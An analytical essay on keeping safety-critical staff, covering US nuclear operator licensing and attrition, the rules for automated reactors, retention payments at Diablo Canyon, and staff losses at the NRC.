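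Training takes 12 to 24 months, depending on the licence, according to *Factors Affecting Hiring and Retaining the Nuclear Workforce*, a survey report for Idaho National Laboratory (Marler and Heler, 2023). In that time, federal licensing rules require candidates to make at least five significant changes to the reactor's power or reactivity, either at the plant or on a simulator that copies its control room (eCFR, *Part 55—Operators' Licenses*). The written examination draws on 14 subjects, from reactor physics to radiation safety, and on seven more for senior operators, including the legal limits on running the plant. An operating test follows, with a walk through the plant and usually a simulator session, where candidates must also show that they can work as part of a crew.

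Candidates who fail can reapply after two months. They must wait six months after a second failure and two years after each later one. A plant may write and grade its own written examination, but the NRC has to approve the questions first.

Applicants need an employer, because a plant has to certify that it needs another operator. The licence expires after six years, or as soon as the holder leaves the company. An operator who moves to another plant needs a new one, although the NRC can waive the examinations for someone with extensive recent experience at a comparable reactor. The law thus makes the training more specific, in Becker's sense, than it would otherwise be, since many of the skills would carry over to a similar plant. A rival that wants to hire a licensed operator has to pay for more training as well as a higher salary. This protects a plant from losing operators only to other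 nuclear plants, because a chip factory that wants someone who understands complicated equipment doesn't need them to hold a licence.

### The minimum crew

The minimum-staffing rule, 10 CFR 50.54(m), dates from July 1983. The NRC wrote it after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island to make sure every plant always had enough licensed operators and senior operators on shift for normal running and emergencies.

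The rule's cost depends on how many people it takes to keep one post filled day and night. The example below covers a single post and does not use the rule's table of crew sizes. The allowances for leave and training are assumptions.

| One post, filled all year | Hours |
|---|---|
| Hours to cover | 8,760 |
| Paid hours per operator | 2,080 |
| Leave | 240 |
| Training and tests | 240 |
| Left for shifts | 1,600 |
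| **Operators needed per post** | **5.5** |

Eleven people can cover two such posts. If one resigns, the other ten each have to work 10% more shifts until a replacement qualifies, perhaps two years later. The plant can't rely freely on overtime, because the NRC also regulates fatigue. Marler and Heler list its guidance on fatigue among the reasons plants added operations staff between 2007 and 2011.

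The staffing rule protects control-room jobs when the rest of the plant is shrinking. Average staffing at American nuclear sites fell by 17.7% between 2011 and 2021 as the industry removed work it considered unnecessary, while the plants kept running at about 90% of capacity. A company looking for savings could cut planners or engineers, but it could not run a reactor with fewer licensed operators than the rule requires.

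A plant could, however, cut staff above the legal minimum. After the attacks of September 2001, plants increased their security staff by 80% to 90% while keeping total staffing constant. Marler and Heler report that operations, engineering and training all lost people as a result. A crew can meet the legal minimum on every shift and still have nobody to spare when someone resigns or falls ill. Each plant decides how many spare operators to employ.

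### Keeping a licence active

Like airline pilots, control-room operators at nuclear plants have to show recent practice. To keep a licence active, an operator has to work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts in every calendar quarter, which is 56 or 60 hours, or about 11% of a full-time quarter. The shifts count only if the operator fills a post that requires a licence and takes responsibility for it, so sitting beside a colleague is not enough.

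Operators who miss the quota keep their licences but cannot use them. To return, they must work at least 40 hours of shifts in the job they will be doing, under a licensed colleague. Those hours must include a full tour of the plant and the handovers between shifts.

Anyone on the regular rota meets the requirement within a couple of weeks. It matters more to licence holders who have moved to day jobs, such as teaching or planning maintenance. To stay active, they have to work five twelve-hour shifts a quarter, or 240 hours a year, which takes them away from their other work. But those hours cover a post the plant had to fill anyway. One post needs 182 twelve-hour shifts in a 91-day quarter. If ten people with day jobs each work five of them, they cover more than 25% of the total, and the plant has ten extra people who can join the rota when someone leaves. Even an operator whose licence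 has become inactive can usually return after a week of supervised shifts, whereas a new recruit needs at least a year.

Control-room shifts help operators' manual skill less than the number of shifts suggests, because a reactor that runs at 90% of capacity spends most of its time at steady power, when there is little to do by hand. Being on shift keeps operators aware of the plant's current state, an awareness that Bainbridge thought people who only monitor tend to lack, but it gives them almost no practice at handling a failure.

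Operators keep in practice through requalification, which every licence holder repeats in cycles of up to two years. They take a written examination each cycle and an operating test every year. Under the standard programme in the eCFR, they rehearse start-ups, shutdowns, loss of coolant and loss of electrical power every year, and stuck control rods, a broken steam line and other faults every two years. They can use a simulator for anything they have no chance to do at the real plant. If the NRC approves, a plant may replace this list with a programme based on its own analysis of the job. No industry is likely to pay for a much fuller version of the simulator practice Bainbridge suggested.

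In the example above, a post would need 4.8 operators instead of 5.5 if nobody spent time on training and tests. Maintaining a skill reserve through requalification therefore costs about 0.7 of a salary per post, plus the cost of instructors and a simulator. This is hardest for a plant that is short of people, because operators have to cover shifts for colleagues who are in training. If an operator fails the annual test, the NRC can require more training before that person returns to work. A manager with no spare operators has a strong reason to want everyone to pass, which may be why the NRC keeps the power to give the tests itself.

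### How many operators leave

For the Idaho survey, Marler and Heler asked human resources managers about hiring and departures between 2020 and 2022. Managers responsible for 66% of the country's 92 operating reactors replied. Marler and Heler call attrition "turnover."

| Share of each group, all sites | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators who left | 4.1% | 5.2% | 7.0% |
| Operators newly hired | 3.4% | 3.1% | 8.0% |
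| Engineers who left | 6.9% | 9.0% | 12.8% |
| Security staff who left | 8.0% | 11.7% | 15.6% |
| All plant staff who left | 5.9% | 7.9% | 9.2% |

Operator attrition rose by 70% in two years, but it started unusually low because few people changed jobs in the first year of the pandemic. Attrition across all nuclear plant staff was 9.5% in 2019, so the 9.2% in 2022 was a return to normal. The survey has no 2019 figure for operators, so it is unclear whether operator attrition of 7.0% is high for this group.

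The 7% figure also covers people outside the control room, because Marler and Heler counted licensed operators together with unlicensed ones, fire brigades and support staff. An operator who leaves shift work for a day job in the same company presumably isn't counted as a departure, even though the control room has lost someone. Attrition among people actively using a licence could be well above or below 7%.

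Operator attrition reached 6.4% in 2022 at companies that run several nuclear sites. At other companies, it rose from 4.3% in 2020 to 10.4% in 2022. A smaller company has fewer people to move around when a crew runs short, but even a large one can't quickly lend a licensed operator to another site, because licences do not transfer between plants.

Plants hired fewer operators than they lost in 2020 and 2021, a combined shortfall of 2.8% of the operator workforce. In 2022, hiring exceeded departures by only one percentage point, and the new hires still had to train. The managers ranked operators as the hardest of seven groups to recruit and security staff as the easiest, although security staff left more than twice as often. A plant can replace a guard much faster than a senior operator, so 7% attrition among operators may be a more serious problem than the higher rate among security staff.

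A hypothetical plant with 40 licensed staff loses 1.6 people a year at 4.1% attrition. If a fifth of trainees drop out or fail and the course takes two years, the plant needs about two entrants a year and has four people in training at any time. At 7.0% attrition, it needs 3.5 entrants a year and has seven people in training. If each trainee costs $200,000 a year in pay and teaching, the higher attrition adds nearly $600,000 a year to the plant's training costs.

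The plant also needs instructors, who usually come from operations, maintenance and engineering, so a plant that expands its classes may have to take experienced operators off shift. In 2022, instructors were leaving at a rate of 8.7% overall and 17.3% at plants outside the fleets. The FAA is also short of instructors.

About four in five of the operators who left in 2022 seem to have had at least three years' service. Those with less accounted for 1.4 points of the 7.0% who left, if both rates use the whole group as their base. Nuclear plants therefore appear to lose most people after paying to train them, when there is more to gain from persuading them to stay, whereas the FAA loses most of its people before they qualify.

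### Why they leave, and what plants offer them

Marler and Heler asked the managers for the main reasons people resigned. The top three were leadership and management, a better career opportunity or change of job, and work-life balance, including changes to work schedules. These answers cover whole companies, so they may reflect engineers and guards more than operators. They also come from managers rather than from the people who resigned.

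Pay is not one of the three, although a "career opportunity" often includes a raise. The complaint about schedules probably applies strongly to control rooms, where someone has to work every night and weekend. Plants also tend to be far from cities, and staff have emergency duties on top of their normal work.

The managers' most common retention tools included extra pay for holding a licence or another skill, technical training, mentoring, career development, help with tuition fees and flexible working. Hiring bonuses and relocation benefits were also common, but only new employees received them, so they give experienced operators no reason to stay. Flexible working often means working from home, which operators on shift cannot do.

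Licence pay fits the job better. It rewards operators for a qualification that the plant needs and would take up to two years to replace, and it compensates them for repeated examinations that most engineers never face. If it stops when an operator gives up the licence, it also discourages moves to day jobs inside the company, which an ordinary raise would not. Unlike a retention payment, it rewards operators for being licensed now and doesn't require them to promise to stay. Marler and Heler did not measure whether any of these tools reduced departures. Operator attrition rose while plants were using them, but it might have risen more without them.

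If former shift workers are willing to do some shifts, a plant might get more for its money by paying them to keep their licences active. They would add to the reserve without returning to full-time nights, which may be why they left shift work.

### New reactors and data centres

For much of the last decade, a young person had good reason to doubt that nuclear plants offered a lifetime career. Thirteen closed between 2013 and 2023. Marler and Heler suggest that closure announcements explain why hiring across the industry fell from 6% of the workforce to 2% around 2013 and 2014. The prospects for a long career have since improved. By the time of their report, most plants had extended their original licences, and some had applied to run for 80 years.

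Demand for electricity from data centres should keep nuclear plants open longer, and it also brings more employers into the market for operators. *NRC proposed rule aims for speedier microreactor licensing* (Acharya, 2026) reports that the NRC wants to get very small reactors into use for data centres, the military, disaster relief and places without a grid connection.

Marler and Heler cite a Department of Energy estimate that building and running 200 gigawatts of new reactors by 2050 would take about 375,000 workers. International agencies estimate that a conventional plant employs around 600 people per gigawatt. At that rate, just running the new reactors would take 120,000 people, two and a half times the roughly 48,000 who worked at American plants when the survey was done. Forecasts this large rarely come true on schedule, and in 2023 Marler and Heler described utilities, reactor developers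 and suppliers as waiting for one another to commit.

A smaller building programme could still strain the supply of operators, because a new plant needs its crews before it sells any electricity. Hiring across the industry rose to 13% in 2019, which Marler and Heler attribute to two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia and to projects abroad. The first of the Vogtle reactors entered commercial service only in 2023. A developer with no operating reactor also has no experienced operators of its own, so the quickest solution is to hire them from existing plants and retrain them.

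Some of the competition comes from outside power generation. The Department of Energy expected its nuclear clean-up sites to need 11,000 operators over five years. These jobs would not involve running reactors, but they might attract the same people. The survey shows that plants were already struggling to recruit operators, but it stops at 2022, before most of the data-centre boom, so it cannot show how many have since accepted such offers.

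### Designs that need no operator in an accident

Another way to deal with a shortage of operators is to design reactors that need fewer of them. The 1983 rule was based on the large reactors of its time. Companies with other designs could ask for an exemption, and the NRC has guidance for judging these requests, which was written in the expectation that automation would change the size and duties of crews. In March 2026 the NRC finished Part 53, a set of regulations for new reactors that gives designers a standing alternative.

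Part 53 divides plants into two classes. In an "interaction-dependent-mitigation" plant, people may have to act to limit an accident. Its operators still need individual licences, but the company proposes its own staffing and must justify it with studies of how people will do the work. A "self-reliant-mitigation" plant limits accidents without human action and can use generally licensed operators. These operators don't apply to the NRC individually, because a general licence covers everyone who meets set conditions.

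To qualify for the second class, a company has to show that its design keeps the consequences of an accident within the safety limits without human action. The version the NRC proposed in 2024 also required that no plausible human error could disable the safety equipment, and that the backup layers of protection worked without people. A company that qualifies trains and examines its generally licensed operators and keeps them in practice under its own programmes.

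According to eCFR, a nuclear plant that uses generally licensed operators must have a staffing plan that provides enough of them to "continually monitor" every fuelled reactor, with someone responsible for the plant at all times. The plan must also cover maintenance, radiation protection, chemistry and similar work. But software can make some judgements that might otherwise fall to a person. For example, eCFR allows a plant to adjust its output to follow demand if an automatic protection system, an automated control system or an operator can block unsafe requests.

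Cost is the main commercial reason for the change. Suppose an operator costs $200,000 a year and keeping one post filled day and night costs $1.1 million. A 1,000-megawatt plant running at 90% of capacity produces 7.9 million megawatt-hours a year, so the post adds 14 cents to the cost of each megawatt-hour. A 5-megawatt reactor produces about 39,000 megawatt-hours, so the same post adds $28. With several posts to fill, such a reactor could hardly compete with anything except diesel. If one person could watch ten of these reactors, each post would add $2.80 per megawatt-hour.

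There is also a safety argument against requiring a conventional crew for a reactor that can cool itself without operators. Its safety does not depend on a tired crew reading the alarms correctly at 3 a.m. If the design works that way, the requirement would use up scarce operators where they add little.

When a safety case assumes no human action, safety depends on the company's analysis. The company has to identify the possible accidents and predict how the plant will behave before anyone has run a reactor of that design for years. Operators are most useful in situations the designers failed to foresee, and the safety case offers little assurance about those. The people left on site may not be able to help either, because they get practice only through the company, and a company that has proved it does not need their help has little reason to provide much training.

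The job may also be hard to fill. A generally licensed operator watches a machine that its designers have shown can manage alone, which comes close to Bainbridge's description of boring but responsible work. The safety case no longer relies on a person to act in an accident, so the post depends mainly on the monitoring requirement, which the NRC could change. The agency is already considering the question. Its *Advanced Reactor Operator Licensing* (2026) lists remote and autonomous operation among the issues for new plants. *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*, by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, notes that the agency asked for public comments on both when it proposed its microreactor rule.

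A sensible applicant would expect the job to end sooner than one at a large reactor. That matters less if the training is short. Companies could also offer a path to an individual licence at a conventional plant, although someone who has only watched a self-running reactor would have much to learn there.

Part 53 could reduce the competition existing plants face for licensed operators, because new reactors that run without conventional crews will hire fewer of them. The large reactors already in service will still need people who can act in an accident, and some of these reactors may need them into the second half of the century. In September 2026 the NRC also proposed an overhaul covering existing plants that would add flexibility in licensing control-room staff (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*). If that made it easier for operators to transfer their licences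 between plants, a plant with a sudden shortage could fill it faster, but neighbouring plants would have to pay more to keep their operators.

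## Nuclear plants with a closing date: paying staff to stay to the end

A company that decides to close a nuclear plant still has to run it safely until the last day. The minimum-staffing rule requires the same number of licensed operators on every shift until then, and the plant also needs most of its other staff. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) owns Diablo Canyon, California's only operating nuclear plant. In its staffing forecast for a planned closure in 2030, PG&E expected to need 1,350 people in 2024 and 1,100 in the final year.

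Staff have a stronger reason to leave as the closing date approaches. Anyone who stays until the end will be competing for work with a thousand colleagues, after those who left early have had first choice of the openings. An operator's licence will also be worth little elsewhere. The company loses the ability to replace people who leave, because an operator who starts training two years before closure may not qualify until the reactor is shutting down.

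### The 2016 plan

In 2016 PG&E agreed with unions and environmental groups to close one of Diablo Canyon's two reactors in November 2024 and the other in August 2025 (PG&E, *Diablo Canyon Enters Full Extended Operations*, 2025). The company promised severance pay and retraining for some staff, and it offered everyone a retention payment, which workers get only if they stay until a set date.

PG&E and IBEW Local 1245's *Letter Agreement No. R3-16-22-PGE* (2019) sets the terms for members of the plant's largest union. Workers could commit to four years, from September 2016 to August 2020, then to another three, ending in August 2023. For each year they earned an extra 25% of base pay, and PG&E normally made the payment between October and December. Base pay excluded overtime but included the premium for holding an operator's licence, so licensed operators received more.

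Workers who resigned, retired, moved to another PG&E job or were fired for misconduct before the end of a commitment period had to repay the pre-tax amount of every payment they had received in that period. They had 60 days to pay whatever PG&E could not deduct from their final wages. If PG&E laid workers off or the plant closed early, workers kept their payments and received part of the payment for the unfinished year, but PG&E owed them nothing for later years.

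The agreement also let workers who completed their commitments spend six months on full pay looking for another job inside PG&E. If they took a lower-paid one, they kept their old pay rate for up to three years. Unlike a bonus alone, these terms make it less risky to stay until the plant closes.

But the last commitment period ended about 14 months before the first reactor was due to close and two years before the second. After that, the only financial reasons to stay would have been severance pay and help finding work. The plant's independent safety committee discussed the plan in June 2017, according to KCBX's *Safety a concern if top employees leave Diablo Canyon before full closure* (2017). One member, Robert Budnitz, worried about the plant running for months without its top employees, and KCBX quoted him as doubting they would stay through the last year.

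### How much, and who paid

PG&E wanted its electricity customers to pay for the programme, so it needed approval from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates the state's utilities. It asked for $352.1 million, assuming that about 1,500 people would stay. PG&E officials told the local paper New Times that they had based the 25% on average industry wages and on what it would take to beat other companies' offers.

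Two groups objected, according to the California Energy Commission's 2023 assessment of the plant. The CPUC's consumer advocates thought customers should pay for the second period but not the first. Closure was eight years away when the first period began, and few people resign over something that distant. Californians for Green Nuclear Power, which wanted the plant to stay open, argued that payments might be necessary only for a few hard-to-fill jobs.

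The second objection has some merit, because PG&E paid managers and office staff at the same rate as reactor operators. Only 113 employees received a premium for an operator's licence or advanced firefighting skills in 2022. Paying only those employees, at roughly $40,000 each, would have cost about $4.5 million a year, compared with around $50 million for the whole programme. But a reactor also depends on people outside the control room, such as the technicians who maintain its instruments. To pay only essential staff, PG&E would have needed a defensible list of who they were, and employees working beside the people on it might have resented being left off.

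In January 2018 the CPUC approved payments to all staff but cut them from 25% of pay to 15%, for a total of $211.3 million. IBEW Local 1245's *CPUC Revised Proposed Decision on the PG&E Joint Proposal* (2018) called the news "disappointing to all of us". Based on its members' conversations with staff, the safety committee told a state senator that 15% seemed inadequate. That September California passed a law, now *Public Utilities Code section 712.7*, ordering the CPUC to approve "full funding". The CPUC then restored the 25%.

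By then, staff had worked for more than two years without knowing what they would receive. PG&E made no payment in 2017, and its accounts show $104.6 million for 2017 and 2018 together. A retention payment keeps people only if they believe they will get it, and here a regulator could cut it after they had signed.

### How the payment loses its hold

Suppose a worker on $120,000 earns a retention payment of $30,000 for each year of a four-year commitment, and a rival offers $40,000 a year more but no retention payment. This example ignores tax, raises and interest, and assumes that PG&E pays at the end of each year and that similar offers will still be available later.

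| Time left in the period | Payments to return | Payments given up | Total cost of leaving | Extra pay from the rival by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | $0 | $120,000 | $120,000 | $160,000 |
| 2 years | $60,000 | $60,000 | $120,000 | $80,000 |
| 1 year | $90,000 | $30,000 | $120,000 | $40,000 |
| 1 month | $90,000 | $30,000 | $120,000 | $3,300 |
| The day after | $0 | $0 | $0 | – |

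At the start, the rival's offer is worth $40,000 more than staying. With three years left the two are equal, and from then on the worker does better to stay. A worker who left in the last month would give up $120,000 to gain $3,300. The day after that month ends, the worker can take the rival's job and keep all four payments.

A second commitment period only partly solves this. It pays $90,000 over three years, but the rival offers $120,000, so the worker still leaves. PG&E gave staff until 1 August 2020 to accept the second period, so it might have had only a month's warning that many of them were leaving, which is far too little time to train replacements.

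When the closing date is known, the solution is to end the last retention period on the day the plant closes. Staff then lose the incentive to stay when the company no longer needs most of them. The company can also work out the total cost in advance, and workers can compare the payment with other offers.

### Did people stay?

PG&E calls the programme a success in its testimony to the CPUC, *Diablo Canyon Power Plant Employee Retention Program* (2023). More than 90% of eligible staff completed the first period, and nearly 97% took part in the second. Neither figure is an attrition rate, and PG&E gives no attrition rate for the years before 2016. The California Energy Commission doesn't give one either in the "Worker Attrition" section of its 2023 assessment.

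If 90% of the plant's 2016 staff were still there four years later, attrition was about 2.6% a year. That would be remarkably low for a plant about to close, since Marler and Heler put attrition across all American nuclear plants at 9.5% in 2019. But the 90% may cover only people who accepted the retention offer. New Times reported that 86% of the IBEW's members at the plant had accepted it. If 90% of those stayed, they would make up only 77% of the original members, and attrition would be as high as 6.2% a year if everyone else left.

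The value for money is just as hard to judge. At 9.5% attrition, 67% of the 1,500 staff would have remained after four years without any payments. Raising that to 90% means keeping about 345 more people, at a cost of roughly $560,000 each for the first period. If half the staff would otherwise have left because of the expected closure, the cost falls to about $320,000 each. Either amount might be reasonable for a licensed operator who couldn't be replaced in time, but it is a lot for someone in an office job.

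The best evidence on the most critical jobs is the safety committee's report for the year to June 2022, which concluded that most operators and instrument technicians had remained. PG&E was also paying people to leave. About 22 staff at the plant had taken voluntary severance and were due to go at the end of June 2022.

Budnitz's doubt about the last year was never tested, because in September 2022, two years before the first reactor was due to close, California reversed its decision to close the plant.

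### Closure postponed

State lawmakers decided to keep Diablo Canyon open until 2030 because of power cuts during a heatwave in 2020 and forecasts of rising demand. Their law required the CPUC to continue funding the retention programme until both reactors stopped. But the existing commitments ran out in August 2023, and PG&E did not apply for new ones until October.

The new programme kept the 25% rate but changed most of the other terms.

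| | Original programme | Extension |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment periods | 4 years, then 3 years | 16, 12, 36 and 22 months |
| Leaving early | Return all payments from that period | The same in the last two periods; nothing to return in the first two, which pay only after they end |
| End of the last period | About 14 months and 2 years before the two closing dates | The day after the second closing date |
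| Approved cost | $352.1 million | $390 million |
| Who pays | PG&E's customers | Customers of all electricity suppliers under the CPUC |

PG&E shortened the first commitments because its workforce had aged. In 2023, 23% of staff could already retire, and the company expected that share to reach 34% by 2028. Someone who could retire at any time is unlikely to sign up for four years and risk having to return $90,000, but might agree to one more year. However, the shorter commitments give everyone else less reason to stay. In the 12-month period, the worker in the example loses at most $30,000 by leaving, a quarter of what was at stake in the original first period.

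PG&E's forecast for 2025 works out to about $43,000 for each of 1,300 staff, compared with roughly $31,000 for the FAA's payment to controllers. PG&E had asked for a total of $407.1 million, which a settlement quoted in *Decision Denying Intervenor Compensation Claim of Community Legal Services* (Atamturk, 2025) reduced to $390 million. Community Legal Services, which said it represented household customers, had wanted payments to stop two years before closure. That would have recreated the gap in the original plan, at the point when PG&E could no longer train replacements. The CPUC approved the settlement in September 2024, after staff had worked more than twelve months of the first sixteen-month period.

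For 2026, the CPUC's *Decision on Pacific Gas and Electric Company's Revenue Requirement* (2025) assigns almost 56% of the cost of extended operation to two other utilities, Southern California Edison and San Diego Gas & Electric. This change is arguably justified, since the state kept the plant open to protect the wider electricity supply.

By the end of 2030, staff who stay throughout will have earned the extra 25% for fourteen years. Ending the payment would cut their income by a fifth even if the plant stayed open, so PG&E may find it hard to withdraw. Diablo Canyon's federal licences now run to 2044 and 2045, according to Nuclear News' *Reports look into the economics of keeping Diablo Canyon open* (2026), but state lawmakers still have to approve operation beyond 2030. Paying the extra 25% for another fifteen years would in effect make it salary, and at the 2029 cost of $58.6 million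 a year would come to almost $880 million before any raises.

PG&E would prefer a single long extension. Its senior director Tom Jones told the safety committee in February 2026 that extending the plant's life in small steps could make it hard to keep qualified staff, according to KCBX's *PG&E reports on Diablo Canyon's future to an independent safety committee* (2026). PG&E has an interest in a long extension, but the argument is sound, because each short extension gives staff a new closing date to worry about. Jones wanted a decision in 2026. By August, the question was moving to the next legislative session, according to *Legislative Briefing on Diablo Canyon* (2026), a notice from Mothers for Peace, a group critical of the plant.

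### When nobody knows the end date

The closing date was never completely firm. In January 2018 the CPUC's president, Michael Picker, said that PG&E should prepare for the possibility of closing in 2020 or 2022, Pacific Coast Business Times reported. The closure was instead postponed by five years. A job that may be automated has an even less certain end, and it may not end on a single day. Software could take over only some of the work, or remove half the posts and leave the others for years.

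A retention payment tied to a calendar date fails if automation arrives earlier or later than planned. If it arrives early, the employer pays people to stay in jobs it no longer needs. If it arrives late, the payment runs out while the employer still depends on the staff, as happened at Diablo Canyon in August 2023. Promising a bonus "when the job ends" avoids the second problem, but few workers would turn down a better offer for a bonus that might be two years away or twenty.

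One alternative is to delay every retention payment by a fixed time. Suppose the worker earns $30,000 a year in retention pay, and the employer pays it three years later, or immediately if it abolishes the job. A worker who resigns at any time after the first three years gives up $90,000. The rival's extra $40,000 a year is only $10,000 more than the retention pay the worker would keep earning, so making up the loss would take nine years. The incentive to stay never suddenly disappears, and nobody has to predict when the job will end.

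This design also has drawbacks. People close to retirement would not wait three years, so they would need shorter terms, as at Diablo Canyon. The agreement would also have to define when a job has ended, because otherwise an employer could avoid paying by keeping workers in jobs with little to do until they resign. PG&E's agreement covers anyone whose services are "no longer required", which is a reasonable start but leaves the judgement largely to the company.

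The employer would also build up a debt. With 1,000 staff, it would owe $90 million on the day it abolished their jobs, when it might be least willing to pay. After seeing a regulator cut a promised 25% to 15%, staff would have good reason to want that money in a separate fund from the start.

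## Inspectors and reviewers at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission

A nuclear plant may not run without enough licensed operators on shift, but the NRC, which enforces this rule, can lose about 16% of its own staff and still approve new reactors. Between January 2025 and April 2026, the agency lost 510 permanent employees and hired 59, while expecting a large increase in applications from reactor developers. The public notices a shortage of air traffic controllers because the FAA delays flights, but a shortage of nuclear inspectors causes no visible disruption, so it can last much longer before anyone acts.

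### What the staff do

Inspectors, licence reviewers and operator examiners are oversight staff, whose job is to check or stop the work of others. Resident inspectors are NRC employees who work full time at a plant. They walk through the plant, watch the operators and check that the company fixes faults properly. A senior resident inspector leads the work at each site, and specialists from the NRC's regional offices visit to inspect subjects such as emergency planning. NRC staff consider plant performance and inspection findings better signs of a safety problem than a company's finances, according to ExchangeMonitor (2025).

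Licence reviewers check a company's safety case before the NRC approves a new facility or a change to an existing one. A single review can need several kinds of expertise. A fuel facility review, for example, might need a nuclear engineer, a fuel-facility inspector and someone who can judge whether the material could accidentally start a chain reaction. Operator examiners approve the written tests for reactor operators and assess candidates on the simulator.

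A company seeking NRC approval supplies most of the evidence and knows its design better than any outsider. A reviewer has to understand the engineering well enough to notice what the company got wrong or left out, much as evaluators of AI models do. The NRC could hire consultants, but many of the people who understand reactors work for the companies it regulates. Reviewers matter even more for reactors that run without a conventional crew under Part 53, because there may be no experienced operators on site to compensate for an error the reviewers miss.

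### How many left

Bradley Crowell, one of the five commissioners who head the NRC, made the figures of 510 departures and 59 hires widely known in May 2026 when he testified to a Senate committee (*Statement of Commissioner Bradley R. Crowell*, 2026). The same figures appear in the NRC's *Briefing on Human Capital and Equal Employment Opportunity* (2026), held eight days earlier, which specifies the exact period and who is included. Other official counts differ because they cover other dates or groups.

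| Period | Staff counted | Left | Hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January to 31 July 2025 | Permanent and temporary | 184, plus 112 who had agreed to leave | 56 |
| 1 January 2025 to 4 April 2026 | Permanent and temporary | 569 | – |
| 1 January 2025 to 19 April 2026 | Permanent | 510 | 59 |
| July 2024 to June 2026 | All employees | About 500 more than joined | – |

The top row comes from the NRC's *August Senate EPW Request*, a 2025 set of written answers to senators. The total of 569 comes from the NRC's *Human Capital and Equal Employment Opportunity Commission Briefing*, the slides for the May 2026 meeting. This total is higher than 510 because it includes temporary staff. The last row comes from *Nuclear Power*, a September 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

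GAO's figure is net of hiring, so it is comparable to 451 (510 losses minus 59 hires). GAO's period also includes the second half of 2024 and the spring of 2026. The NRC grew from 2,812 people to 2,885 during 2024, so the extra 50 or so losses probably came after April 2026 or were temporary staff.

The NRC lost 510 people in just under sixteen months, which is about 393 a year, or nearly 14% of its January 2025 workforce. Jennifer Golder, the NRC's chief human capital officer, told commissioners that attrition had ranged from 5% to 11 or 12% over the previous 20 years and was usually about 7%. Golder expected attrition in 2026 to be similar to 2025, then fall back to 7% or 8%. The NRC's *Briefing on Human Capital and Equal Employment Opportunity* (2025) had earlier forecast 10.8%, but only for the fiscal year to September 2025, and many people who had already agreed to go were leaving after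 that.

At 7% attrition, the NRC would have lost about 262 people in the same sixteen months, so roughly 248 of the departures were beyond normal turnover. The NRC also hired only 59 people in that period, when it would have hired 360 at its fiscal 2024 pace of about 277 a year. Some of the 277 may have been temporary staff, but the federal hiring freeze, which lasted until January 2026 for the NRC, seems to have shrunk the agency about as much as the extra departures did.

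### Paying inspectors to leave

In 2025 the federal government offered its employees deferred resignation, which let them stop work and stay on the payroll until they left some months later. At the NRC, 112 people accepted. The NRC list of their posts shows that thirteen had "inspector" in their job titles, including seven senior resident inspectors and a resident inspector. Six of the senior resident inspectors worked in Region II, which covers the south-east. The list also includes an engineer who examined operators of research reactors.

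Each of the seven people led the NRC's daily oversight of a plant, though they are a small part of the 510. By June 2025 the agency was advertising for senior resident inspectors at seven sites. The best candidates are probably already inspectors, so filling one of these posts often opens a vacancy elsewhere, as happens when the FAA moves a controller to a busier tower.

Every NRC employee could take the offer, whereas the FAA excluded controllers and other safety-critical staff from its version. A similar exclusion at the NRC would have kept the government from paying inspectors to leave posts that the agency then had to advertise, although inspectors who had reached retirement age could still have retired. The NRC told senators that it had shared most of the work among other staff, moved people to higher-priority jobs and dropped several low-priority tasks.

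### Why they left

The slides break down departures by type, for permanent and temporary staff together.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to 4 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retirement | 117 | 195 | 144 |
| Resignation | 57 | 160 | 31 |
| Transfer out of the agency | 55 | 9 | 2 |
| Removal, failed probation or expired appointment | 14 | 22 | 5 |
| Death | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **249** | **387** | **182** |

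About two-thirds of the permanent staff who left had retired, and GAO attributes most of the net loss to voluntary retirement. That explains little about why they left. Before the losses, a third of NRC employees were already eligible to retire, double the government-wide average, according to FEDweek. That would be about 960 people, and more than a third of them left within sixteen months. Someone with a full pension can leave as soon as the job gets worse, so a sudden wave of retirements may reflect working conditions as much as age.

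Deferred resignation accounts for at most 112 of the 248 unusual departures, and some of those people would have retired that year anyway.

In exit surveys, staff gave telework, stress and pay as their main reasons for leaving. Golder reported no percentages, so it is unclear how far one outweighed another. The complaint about telework fits the timing, since the NRC brought staff back to the office in 2025 under the new administration's policy. An audit described by FEDweek, which put turnover at 7.4%, had listed telework and flexible schedules among the agency's notable retention measures. Reviewers who could work from home lost a valuable benefit that cost the agency little. The return to the office can't explain why resident inspectors left, because they have to be at the plant.

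Fear of dismissal probably mattered more than actual dismissals. In May 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to reorganise and cut staff, with a possible exception for new reactor licensing. By August the agency had told senators that it planned no involuntary layoffs and would rely on attrition. Only 22 people left that year through removal, failed probation or expired appointments. However, the new structure did not take effect until June 2026, so staff spent about a year not knowing where they would work or for whom. Mike King, the agency's executive director for operations, called the uncertainty "a major source of anxiety" but thought the reorganisation plan had largely removed it.

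Relying on attrition avoids layoffs, but the agency can't choose who leaves. People with a pension or a good offer from industry are the most likely to leave, and they are often the most experienced.

Industry has more reason to make such offers now that developers are designing new reactors. In Becker's terms, much of what a reviewer learns is general training, because a company applying for a licence can use it too. NRC officials and most of the people GAO interviewed outside the agency said attrition and competition from industry had worsened in recent years. Golder said some senior leaders had left for industry. Nobody has published how many of the people who resigned went to work for companies the NRC regulates, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

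The NRC has tried to compete by paying more retention incentives, but King told commissioners that its higher-graded staff were reaching the legal limits on federal pay. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) recommended adopting the government's "special rates" of pay and giving technical experts more ways to advance. Special rates could help retain mid-grade engineers, but they would do little for senior specialists whose pay is already at the legal limit, which only Congress can raise.

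### GAO's review of September 2026

GAO interviewed NRC officials and outside stakeholders, examined two years of staffing changes, and checked how the agency had used the new powers Congress gave it in the ADVANCE Act of July 2024. The act lets the NRC hire people directly, set pay more flexibly, and award bonuses for hiring and performance. By July 2026 the agency had awarded $335,000 in performance bonuses to 18 people but had not used its new hiring or pay-setting powers.

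The bonuses averaged about $18,600 and reached fewer than 1% of staff. PG&E planned to pay 1,300 people at a single plant about $43,000 each in 2025. Performance bonuses also reward past work, so unlike PG&E's payments, they don't require anyone to stay.

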